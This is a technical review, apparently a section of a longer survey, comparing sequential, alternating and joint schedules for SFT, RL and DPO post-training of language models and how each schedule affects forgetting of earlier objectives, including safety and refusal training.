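Fernando and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for every run. A developer who wanted to preserve what the model learned in the first stage would probably try a lower rate in the second. Mix, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT could also stop early, once they reached a trade-off that a preliminary ALRIGHT run had achieved. The sequential runs used their whole budget, and a longer final stage gives the model more time to forget. A better-tuned sequential run might therefore close part of the 20-point gap. A run that replayed some first-stage data in the second stage would have been a useful fifth method.

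Mix took up to 53% longer than the matching sequential run on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama, while the alternating methods added very little time. Fernando and colleagues attribute this to holding the computations for two losses in memory at once. But a developer can process the two batches one after the other, add the gradients and then make a single update, which needs little more memory than training on one objective. Each Mix update would still use two batches, so a Mix run with half as many updates would process about as much data as an ALRIGHT run.

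The MAXRIGHT figures also exclude the two separate runs that estimate the lowest achievable losses. Each is as long as a full training run, although a developer can reuse the results for every value of λ.

This experiment is good evidence that fine-grained mixing of the two objectives works better than two long stages at these settings. It gives little reason to prefer alternation to joint training, though alternation is simpler to implement when the two losses need data in different formats.

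### Alternating SFT with reinforcement learning

Much of the work since then combines SFT with RL to train models to reason. Both methods usually train on the same mathematics problems, SFT with worked solutions from a stronger model and RL with a reward for correct final answers. The two objectives are therefore closer to each other than instruction following and human preferences are, but they can still conflict. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that SFT on long reasoning helps with hard questions but makes answers wordy and lowers scores on easy ones, while RL encourages shorter answers.

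Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that SFT overwrites what a model has learned from RL. They trained Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialized in mathematics, and found that SFT moved the weights much further than RL in every layer. When they undid a random half of the weight changes, the RL model's average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 29.9%, but the SFT model's fell only from 29.3% to 28.4%. Most of SFT's changes were apparently unnecessary, whereas the smaller changes from RL mattered.

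The difference in update size may come partly from the learning rates, which are 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL in the main experiments. AdamW rescales gradients, so its step size depends mostly on the learning rate, and a tenfold higher rate could by itself make SFT's changes much larger. Learning from on-policy answers may also keep RL's changes small. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that RL might overwrite SFT instead if RL made the larger updates.

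Their method, MIFO, alternates between RL and SFT while limiting how much SFT can change:

1. During an RL phase, the model attempts each question eight times. If at most one attempt succeeds, the question goes into a buffer with a correct worked solution.
2. When the buffer is full, the software finds the half of the model's weight tensors (its matrices and vectors of weights) that RL has changed most. It counts earlier RL phases too, with less weight on older ones.
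3. It freezes those tensors and runs SFT on the buffer. The loss covers only the 20% of tokens in each solution where the model is most uncertain about what comes next.
4. It empties the buffer, unfreezes the weights and returns to RL.

The phase length is therefore not fixed. As the model improves, fewer questions enter the buffer, so the RL phases grow longer.

Yuan and colleagues averaged scores over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model with 7 billion weights scored 54.3 when trained with MIFO and 49.3 when trained with SFT followed by RL. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the scores were 40.0 and 33.5.

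Alternation alone accounts for little of this gain. On the smaller model, plain alternation scored 34.0, only half a point above the sequential run. Adding only the restriction to uncertain tokens raised this to 39.2, adding only the freezing raised it to 38.4, and adding both raised it to 40.0. These final scores don't measure forgetting directly, which would require testing the model before and after each SFT phase. The ablation also doesn't test whether freezing a random half of the tensors would work as well.

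Other methods train on the two losses jointly. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both in every batch and adjusts their weights according to the model's uncertainty, and *UFT* also merges SFT and RL into a single process. In the evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, SRFT scored 54.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model, about as well as alternation with both protections, although it used far more data.

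### Software errors in the sequential baseline

All these methods seemed to beat SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of that advantage to errors in widely used training software.

The more damaging error was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit in memory. Training software often splits a batch into several parts and adds up their gradients before making an update. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in main memory to save space on the GPU, the update used only the first part's gradient. A smaller error, in OpenRLHF and other packages, gave each part equal weight even when some contained far more text than others. Fixing both errors raised the average SFT score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0. The DeepSpeed error weakened only the baselines, because the competing methods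 ran on software that didn't have it.

The six tests behind those averages are the same six that Yuan and colleagues used, so the results fit in one table.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Schedule | Average in Yuan and colleagues | Average in Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | One objective | 48.9 | 53.8 |
| SFT, then RL | Sequential | 49.3 | 58.9 |
| ReLIFT | Alternating, no protection | 50.6 | 50.5 |
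| SRFT | Joint | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| MIFO | Alternating, protected | 54.3 | Not tested |

The corrected sequential run scored 4.6 points higher than MIFO's published result. Yuan and colleagues took some of their baseline scores from the ReLIFT paper, and their SFT score of 48.9 is close to what Limozin and colleagues got with the faulty software. The comparison with MIFO is indirect, because the two groups trained for different lengths of time and may have worded their prompts differently. MIFO used far fewer worked solutions, so it may still be useful when those are scarce.

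On Llama-3.1-8B, which has had less training in mathematics, the difference was greater. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five tests, against 21.5 for the best of the mixed methods. This seems to be because RL needs some successes to learn from. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a question fail, none scores above the group's average and the question has no effect. A model that solves a question 5% of the time fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. At a success rate of 60%, this happens less than once in a thousand groups. After SFT, Llama began RL with a success rate of about 60%. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran stayed below 30% throughout training.

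With 50 RL updates instead of 500, the sequential run still beat every mixed method on the mathematics tests and used about 41% as much computation as ReLIFT.

This result has some limits. Limozin and colleagues repeated their own sequential runs three times, but they reran only ReLIFT and one other competing method, once each, and took the remaining scores from published papers. SRFT did better on tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9. They also did not try a mixed method after proper SFT, which might do better still.

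Fernando and colleagues built their experiments on OpenRLHF, so the same errors could have affected their SFT updates. But all four of their methods include SFT run in OpenRLHF, so the errors are less likely to explain the gap between the methods.

### Whether the two stages can be separated

Sequential training did worse than fine mixing in one set of experiments and better in the other, but the tests measured different things. Fernando and colleagues wanted the model to retain what it learned from each dataset. In the reasoning experiments, only final accuracy counts, so a first stage can succeed by preparing the model for the second, even if the model later departs from the worked solutions.

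Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue from theory in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that the two stages cannot be decoupled. One reason to expect this is that if SFT has reached the lowest possible loss on its data, later RL can only leave that loss the same or raise it. Similarly, if RL has reached the highest possible reward, later SFT can only leave the reward the same or lower it.

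A higher SFT loss is not always harmful, though. In the experiments by Limozin and colleagues, SFT on Qwen produced answers of about 5,000 tokens, in the verbose style of the stronger model. RL then shortened them to about 3,700 tokens while accuracy rose. The model lost part of what SFT had taught it, but the lost verbosity was not worth keeping. If SFT had taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, a similar loss would be harmful and could go unnoticed, because a reward for correct mathematics does not measure refusals.

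The choice of SFT method also affects how much a model gains from RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tried many versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles and followed each with identical RL. For one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that trained only on tokens the model already considered highly probable scored best after SFT but worst after RL.

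Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to worked solutions that the model would never write itself. During RL the model learns from its own answers, so it rarely gets to use what it learned from those solutions. Their remedy is to multiply the SFT loss on token *t* of a solution by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_\beta(y_j)}.$$

Here T is the length of the solution, $\pi_\theta(y_j)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to token *j* given the preceding text, and $\pi_\beta(y_j)$ is the probability under the model that generated the solution. The constant γ is at most 1 and limits the influence of distant tokens. If γ is 1 and ten tokens remain, each half as probable under the model being trained as under the generating model, the weight is about 0.001. The software limits extreme values to keep training stable.

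On the same puzzles and model, this weighting raised accuracy after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%. The model's weights also moved less during RL. The method therefore reduces drift in the second stage by changing the first stage, without alternating between them.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* also reports that SFT scores can favour simple or repetitive data and do not reliably predict the gains from RL. In *PriFT* (2026), a model trained with an SFT variant called DFT was better than the ordinary SFT model before RL but gained less from RL. A developer who tunes the SFT stage by its own score may therefore end up with a weak sequential baseline even when the software is correct. For a fair comparison with alternating or joint training, the developer would choose the SFT settings by the result after RL.

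## Experiments that train one preference after another

SFT, DPO and RL use different losses and often different data, which makes it hard to tell why training with one overwrites what a model learned from another. A cleaner test uses DPO in both stages and changes only the preference. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues ran this test on four datasets with two objectives each, training on the objectives in both orders.

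The objectives in HH-RLHF are helpfulness and harmlessness, and fewer than 1% of the prompts appear in both halves of the dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF has the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs match a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. HelpSteer2 has ratings for verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback has ratings for instruction following and honesty.

Bhandari and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant. Each stage made one pass through at most 9,000 preference pairs, and the second stage continued training the LoRA adapter from the first. The DPO reference model was the model at the start of the current stage. But when they tested both objectives after each stage, they compared every model with the original Llama model.

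The two reported scores are reward margin and relative preference accuracy. A pair's reward margin is β[Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l)], the quantity inside the DPO loss, with β = 0.3 and the original model as the reference. Relative preference accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half. The original model therefore has a margin of 0 on every pair and an accuracy of 50%.

Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 20 below that of the rejected answer, and training narrows the gap to 15. The margin is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the pair counts as a success even though the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. An accuracy of 60% means that training shifted 60% of the pairs toward the preferred answer. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more probable may be higher or lower than 60%.

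### Which preferences survived the second stage

The table gives relative preference accuracy as a percentage. Its last column comes from the first stage of training in the opposite order, when the model had trained only on the other objective.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 | First objective after training only on the second |
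|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 38.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 41.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 | 51.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 | 73.5 |
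| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on each objective fell when the model trained on the other, but both accuracies stayed above 50%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at about 96%. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective helped the other.

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the contrast to the strength of each objective's training signal and the compatibility of the two objectives. Signal strength does vary widely, with harmlessness training producing an average margin of 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.9 on HH-RLHF. But a strong signal did not always prevent a later decline. Verbosity reached a margin of 4.0 and an accuracy of 86.1%, then lost six points.

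Compatibility between the two objectives could explain the results of all eight runs. In the three runs where performance on the first objective did not drop, training only on the second raised accuracy on the first to at least 73.5%. In the other five, that accuracy was 51.4% or lower. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore have survived partly because the preferred helpful answers in that dataset are mostly benign, not only because the harmlessness signal was strong.

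This suggests a check that takes little compute. Before adding an objective, a developer can train a copy of the original model on the new objective alone and test it on the old one. The evidence for this check is thin, because the eight runs come from only four pairs of objectives. The amount of training also varied, from about 60 updates per stage on HelpSteer2 to 875 on UltraFeedback.

### The effects of two stages roughly add up

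There is a theoretical reason why such a check could work. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, study sequential training with DPO and similar losses when the reference is reset at every stage. These losses depend on the model only through its change from the reference. If each stage reaches a unique exact minimum, a dataset shifts the log-probability gap between two answers by the same amount wherever the stage starts. After two stages, the model is

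$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(f_1(x,y) + f_2(x,y)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the changes due to each dataset. A sum is the same in either order, so the order of the stages makes no difference to the final model.

Real training stops short of the exact minimum, but the margins that Bhandari and colleagues report come close to this prediction. On HH-RLHF, training only on helpfulness gives a helpfulness margin of 0.731, and training only on harmlessness gives −0.508. These add up to 0.223, and the two sequential runs ended at 0.228 and 0.283. The next table shows the same comparison for every objective.

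| Objective | Margin after training on it alone | Sum of the two separate effects | Final margin when trained first | Final margin when trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 4.05 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
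| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 14.07 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| UltraFeedback instruction following | 8.20 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 5.33 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

Thirteen of the 16 final margins lie within 15% of the sum. On HH-RLHF, for example, harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so reversing the order would not have avoided most of that drop. Across all four datasets, each objective's final accuracy differs by at most four points between the two orders. Fernando and colleagues found a much stronger advantage for the objective trained last, but their stages were often longer and they combined two kinds of loss.

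Bhandari and colleagues included no joint run, so their results can't show whether joint training would have kept more of both preferences. In theory, joint and sequential training can produce different results. For example, if two datasets contain the same pairs, two stages with a reset reference produce twice the change of one joint run.

Tamine and colleagues compared sequential and joint training on a small scale. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources of prompts and trained SmolLM, a model with 135 million weights, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. The sequential and joint models assigned the higher probability to different answers on 1.3% of test pairs with three sources, and on 3.0% with all nine. The largest difference between the schedules was 1.2 to 1.4 times the largest difference between repeated runs of one schedule. The preferences in all nine sources favor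 generally good answers, so this close agreement may not extend to objectives that conflict.

### Gains and losses behind a steady average

The average margin can rise while accuracy falls, so a developer who tracks only the margin can miss the decline. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others.

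Bhandari and colleagues compared each pair before and after the second stage using a third score: the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. This score uses no reference model and does not favour short answers.

In the experiment that trained coherence and then verbosity, the mean coherence score rose by just 0.004, but only 43.1% of the pairs improved. The small average change hid larger gains and losses. When Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by their score after the first stage, the lowest quarter had gained 0.035 on average and the highest quarter had lost 0.019.

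On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training also reduced helpfulness most in the highest quarter, by 0.093, and left the lowest quarter unchanged. On UltraFeedback, the highest quarter instead gained 0.81 on instruction following and 1.03 on honesty, far more than any other quarter. A model's strongest preferences after one stage can therefore be the ones that the next stage weakens most or reinforces most.

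Some of the losses in the highest quarters may be regression to the mean. A pair can reach the top quarter partly by chance in the first stage, and any further training would tend to bring it back down. This effect cannot explain the gains on UltraFeedback.

### Gradients and adapter weights

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second objective pushed directly against the first. At five to eight points in each second stage, they computed the gradient of the old objective on a fixed batch and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the current gradient. The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average cosine in each run was between −0.007 and +0.028.

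They conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of forgetting, and that drift or a difference in signal strength fits the results better. They call this evidence suggestive because the measurements cover only the adapter's weights and one fixed batch. The evidence also doesn't fit easily with the models' behaviour. Training only on harmlessness cut helpfulness accuracy on HH-RLHF from 50% to 38.1%, so the two objectives conflicted in effect, and noisy gradients over 84 million weights tend to have a cosine near zero anyway.

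The movement of the adapter weights is even weaker evidence. The second stage moved the weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of the adapter's length, in a direction almost perpendicular to the first-stage adapter (cosines between −0.007 and +0.004). Bhandari and colleagues warn that these figures depend on how the adapter's weights are scaled. Doubling one matrix in a LoRA pair and halving the other leaves the model unchanged but changes the measured angle.

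LoRA's starting values are a further problem. LoRA normally starts one matrix of each pair at random values and the other at zero. For an adapter of this shape, the random values alone form a vector of length about 48.9, and the measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4, so the adapter vector still consisted mostly of its random starting values. Any later movement would be nearly perpendicular to those values, whatever the objectives were.

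### Sequential Preference Optimization

This study has no joint run, covers only one model and one random seed, and scores fixed answers. A model might rank a refusal above a harmful answer and still generate something unlike either. Studies of methods that protect earlier preferences address some of these limitations, because they usually evaluate generated answers and include plain sequential training as a baseline.

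Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, start from a constrained problem: maximize the new reward while staying close to the previous model and keeping the old rewards above a threshold. For two stages, this leads to the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\varphi_2 - \alpha\,\varphi_1]\big).$$

Here $\varphi_2$ is how far the second stage has moved the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and $\varphi_1$ is how far the first stage moved the same gap. The value of $\varphi_1$ is fixed before the second stage begins. The constant α sets the strength of the protection, and α = 0 gives plain sequential DPO.

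The extra term changes each pair's weight in the gradient. Suppose the first stage moved the gap by 40 against the answer that the second stage prefers. With β and α both at 0.1, the pair's weight starts at 0.40 instead of 0.50. If the gap had moved by 40 in favour of that answer, the weight would start at 0.60. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the two preferences agree and stops earlier on pairs where they disagree.

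This method needs no old data, but it can protect old preferences only on the prompts in the current dataset. It suits PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the same pairs of answers for both objectives. It may work less well on data like HH-RLHF, where the prompts for the two objectives hardly overlap.

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, using a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with added refusals that sharpened the conflict between the two. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with their method, using AlpacaEval questions for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF questions for harmlessness.

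| Compared with | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 13B | Harmlessness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 78.0% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |
| Joint DPO on merged labels | 77.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.0% |

With 7 billion weights, the method kept more helpfulness than plain sequential training but lost some harmlessness. With 13 billion, it did better on both because the plain sequential model had begun to give extremely simple answers.

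The joint baseline was weak. Lou and colleagues gave each pair a single label that put harmlessness first, and they chose the label at random when both answers were harmless. This discarded the helpfulness labels on pairs where following them could not have favored a harmful answer. A joint run with a separate loss for each set of labels would have been a fairer comparison.

The comparison with plain sequential training is more convincing. On 200 safe questions, the plain sequential model refused to answer 62.5% of the time after one pass of harmlessness training and 46.0% after five, while the protected model never refused.

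Another experiment used four objectives, each rewarding answers that contained a different special token. One answer can contain all four tokens, so the objectives need not compete. After four stages of plain sequential DPO, 99.7% of answers contained the last token, but none contained all four. With protection, 50.3% contained all four. The additive pattern in the margins reported by Bhandari and colleagues therefore has limits, because generated answers can lose behavior trained in earlier stages even when the objectives are compatible.

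### LifeAlign and orthogonal updates

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines three protections, one of which is replay. After each stage, a random 20% of its data goes into a buffer of fixed size, and the next stage trains on the buffer and the new data together.

They also change the DPO loss. If *r* is the DPO margin, the new loss is

$$-(1-\sigma(r))^2 \log \sigma(r).$$

The first factor is 0.25 when *r* is 0 and 0.014 when *r* is 2. Ordinary DPO already puts less weight on pairs that the model ranks well, and this factor reduces their weight much further. Replayed pairs therefore have little effect unless the model has begun to forget them.

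The third protection acts on the weights after each stage. The software keeps the main directions of the stage's LoRA update that account for 90% of its squared size and discards the rest as noise. It then halves the part of the result that lies along earlier updates, leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, and adds both to the model.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They evaluated the model by averaging two measures of word overlap with reference answers and a score from a language-model judge.

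| Method | Average final score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 22.34 | 39.72 |
| Sequential with ordinary replay | 32.22 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | 37.67 | 57.42 |
| Joint | 38.00 | 57.01 |

Replay alone closed more than half of the gap between plain sequential and joint training. In an ablation scored by the judge, the new loss raised the replay score from 49.11 to 51.83, the treatment of the weights raised it to 55.63, and using both raised it to 57.42. LifeAlign also scored higher than ordinary replay in all three task orders that Li and colleagues tried.

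Plain sequential training did worse here than the results of Bhandari and colleagues would suggest. Each task used three passes of SFT, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and then three passes of DPO, so the model had far more opportunity to drift. The word-overlap measures also penalize a change of style even when the answer is still good. Joint training, the most useful comparison for a developer, matched LifeAlign without any special techniques. LifeAlign is mainly useful when a new preference is added late and retraining on everything would cost too much.

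In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) restrict each new stage to directions that earlier updates barely used. They trained a Llama-3 model on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order. When the helpfulness and truthfulness data came from UltraFeedback, the final rate of harmless answers was 52.7% for plain DPO, 58.4% for Lou and colleagues' method, and 87.3% for OrthAlign. Helpfulness was about the same for all three. The protection weakened when more directions were open to the new stage. In a test with two objectives, raising the number from 12 to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8% to 81.3%.

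### Adding objectives without dropping the old ones

A developer with many objectives can also add them one at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RL on 15 preferences. Training starts with one objective and adds another when recent rewards for all the active objectives are close to their best values in the current stage, or after 100 updates at the latest. The objectives on which answers score worst receive more weight.

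On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the average over 16 test scores was 32.8 before training, 39.3 after joint training and 44.8 with this method. An adapted version of Sequential Preference Optimization scored 6.6. Its score on a test of recognizing toxic comments fell from 49% to 5%, whereas guessing between two labels would get about half right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and not just forgotten earlier preferences. Tong and colleagues had to divide the data by source as a stand-in for separate preferences, and they ran each method once.

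The average lead over joint training comes mostly from OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusal that supplies two of the 16 scores. On the Qwen3 model, those two scores account for the entire lead, and joint training was ahead by about 0.4 points on average across the other 14. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, they account for 4.4 points of a 5.3-point lead.

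## Experiments with long repeated cycles, and when training oscillates

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data. The company first trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the customer then trains it on a task, sometimes with harmful examples in the data. In this sequential setup, the customer's training can undo the refusals. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed returning to the safety data repeatedly during the customer's training, and they describe their method as the first to do this.

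Their loop makes K₁ updates on safety data, then K₂ updates on the customer's data, and repeats for about 20 cycles. K₁ and K₂ add up to 1,000, so the phases are far longer than those in the coin-flip method of Fernando and colleagues.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The customer's task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and 10% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 unseen malicious instructions that a moderation model flags as unsafe. The last two columns of the table show results for Lisa, a version that also penalizes drift.

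| Safety/task updates per cycle | Harmful score, plain alternation | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.5 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.7 |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1 |
| 0/1,000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0 |

The model scored 33.9 before the customer's stage, so ordinary fine-tuning added almost 18 points. Using a tenth of the updates for safety reduced that increase by only 3.2 points, and using half reduced it by 5.6.

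Each row changes both the share of safety updates and the length of the phases, so the table can't separate their effects. A run with 10 safety updates and 90 task updates per cycle would have helped. The nearest comparison is a joint baseline that mixed 1,000 safety examples with the customer's 5,000. It scored 43.9, better than the 500/500 schedule, although only a sixth of its data was for safety. This suggests that long phases waste much of the safety training. But the gap is only two points, and ordinary fine-tuning at nominally the same settings varied by more than that between two experiments, scoring 51.6 in one and 46.2 in the other.

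### Drift between switches

Huang and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved between switches. The 900/100 schedule had the least drift and the lowest loss on the safety data. It was also the only schedule they plotted in which the gradient of the combined loss approached zero. They conjecture that large drift moves the model to weights that suit one loss but not the other.

Lisa therefore adds to the loss in every phase the kind of penalty that shrank the swing in the one-weight example:

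$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $w$ denotes the current weights, $w_t$ the weights at the last switch, and $\rho$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is $\rho(w - w_t)$, so the pull back towards $w_t$ grows with distance from it.

Another baseline instead penalized distance from the original safety-trained model throughout, and its task accuracy averaged only 18%, compared with 95% for Lisa.

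With 100 safety updates and 900 task updates per cycle, raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 40.9, and raising it to 10 lowered the score to 36.3. Task accuracy fell by less than a point. Averaged over datasets with 0% to 30% harmful examples, Lisa's harmful score was 39.6, which was 6.5 points lower than the 46.1 for plain alternation. The reduction was between 7.0 and 9.4 points when the data contained harmful examples, and there was none when the data was clean. The effect on accuracy varied on harder tasks. On grade-school math problems, Lisa lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 from 23.0% to 17.9% but raised that of Mistral-7B from 23.4% to 28.0%.

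Most of the protection came from the penalty rather than the safety data. With the penalty but no safety phases, the average harmful score was 32.5, lower than Lisa's, but task accuracy was 87%. Without switches, the penalty keeps pulling the model back toward its starting weights. Returning to the safety data may have helped mainly by moving the reference point, which let the model learn the task. Huang and colleagues could have tested this by resetting $w_t$ every 1,000 updates without using any safety data.

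They also prove that Lisa converges, under four main conditions:

- ρ is greater than L, the fastest rate at which either loss's gradient can change as the weights move.
- Each phase finds an exact minimum of its penalized loss.
- Some subsequence of the weights at the switches approaches a limit.
- The losses and the penalty together satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat a function can be near a stationary point.

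L is hard to estimate for a language model, and 100 updates are unlikely to reach an exact minimum.

Even when these conditions hold, the swing can persist. The theorem shows that the gradient of the safety loss after a safety phase and the gradient of the task loss after a task phase come to cancel out, but these gradients are taken at two different points. In the one-weight example with ρ = 10, θ keeps moving between 0.048 and −0.048, where the gradients are −0.952 and +0.952, which sum to zero.

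Later tests of Lisa give mixed results. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) compared it with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and with Vaccine, a method that changes the earlier safety stage. On harmless customer data, attacks on models trained with Lisa succeeded up to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for the other two methods. When 30% of the data was harmful, Lisa was the safest of the three. *LSSF* (2026) and *Safety Anchor* (2026) still use Lisa as a baseline with its published settings. Those settings may not suit new models and tasks, so such comparisons could understate how well Lisa can perform.

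### Recovery before a document comes round again

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that when training repeats a fixed cycle, performance on an objective can stop falling before training returns to it. They fine-tuned Pythia language models on news articles in a fixed order, made ten updates on each article before moving to the next, and went through the list five times. After each article, they measured the loss on every article in the list.

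Yang and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion weights on 100 articles, repeated in the same order. The loss on the first article rose as the model trained on the others, but in the second pass it peaked at about the 60th article and then fell. The model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that pass before it saw the first article again. When they shuffled the order in every pass, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

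The articles had no systematic overlap and never appeared together in one input. Their order was random, so neighbouring articles were no more alike than any others at the start. Training seems to have made the model represent neighbours more similarly. Updates on one article then lowered the loss on the articles just before and just after it by about the same amount.

Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small model with two kinds of weights. Each article *i* is a fixed vector $x_i$, a matrix P changes slowly, and a vector w changes quickly. In the simplest version, training on article *i* has two steps:

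1. Move P slightly, so that $Px_i$ gets closer to the current w.
2. Set w equal to $Px_i$.

At the first step on each article, w still has its value from the previous article, so each article's representation moves towards that of the one before it. Over many passes, the representations form a ring in the order of training. As w moves round the ring, it approaches the first article's position before training returns to that article. The weights of the real language model followed a similar path. Yang and colleagues plotted the last layer's weights along their three main directions of movement and found a helix that made one turn per pass and gradually converged.

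Recovery was much stronger at 410 million weights than at 160 million. Models trained from scratch recovered less than pretrained ones, and needed at least eight layers and a width of 512 to show a noticeable effect. Recovery was also stronger with more updates per article and with the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. Models did not recover with a learning rate of 0.001 and only one update per article. The effect persisted with 200 articles, with a falling learning rate and with small changes to the text in each pass. It also appeared when only 20 articles kept a fixed order and 20 to 100 new ones followed them in each pass.

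The next table compares fixed and shuffled orders by the loss on each article just before the model trained on it, averaged over the second to fifth passes.

| Model size | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This measure favours the fixed order because it tests each article when recovery is greatest. It does not show that a fixed order produces a better final model across all the articles. The experiment tested memory for particular texts, which may behave differently from a general tendency such as refusing harmful requests.

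Still, the linear theory can't fully explain this result, because it treats the similarity between tasks as fixed, whereas here the order of training changed how similarly the model treated the articles. A developer who trains on many domains in a fixed cycle could see the same effect. Testing the model on a domain just before training returns to it would then understate how much the model forgot in the middle of the cycle. With only two objectives, the model has no sequence longer than two to learn, and Yang and colleagues used at least ten articles.

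### When a penalty weight overshoots

Oscillation can also occur when every update uses all the objectives, if training keeps changing their relative weights. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model to score helpfulness, called the reward, and another to score harm, called the cost. They then use RL to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The policy, which is the language model in training, maximizes

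$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda J_C(\theta).$$

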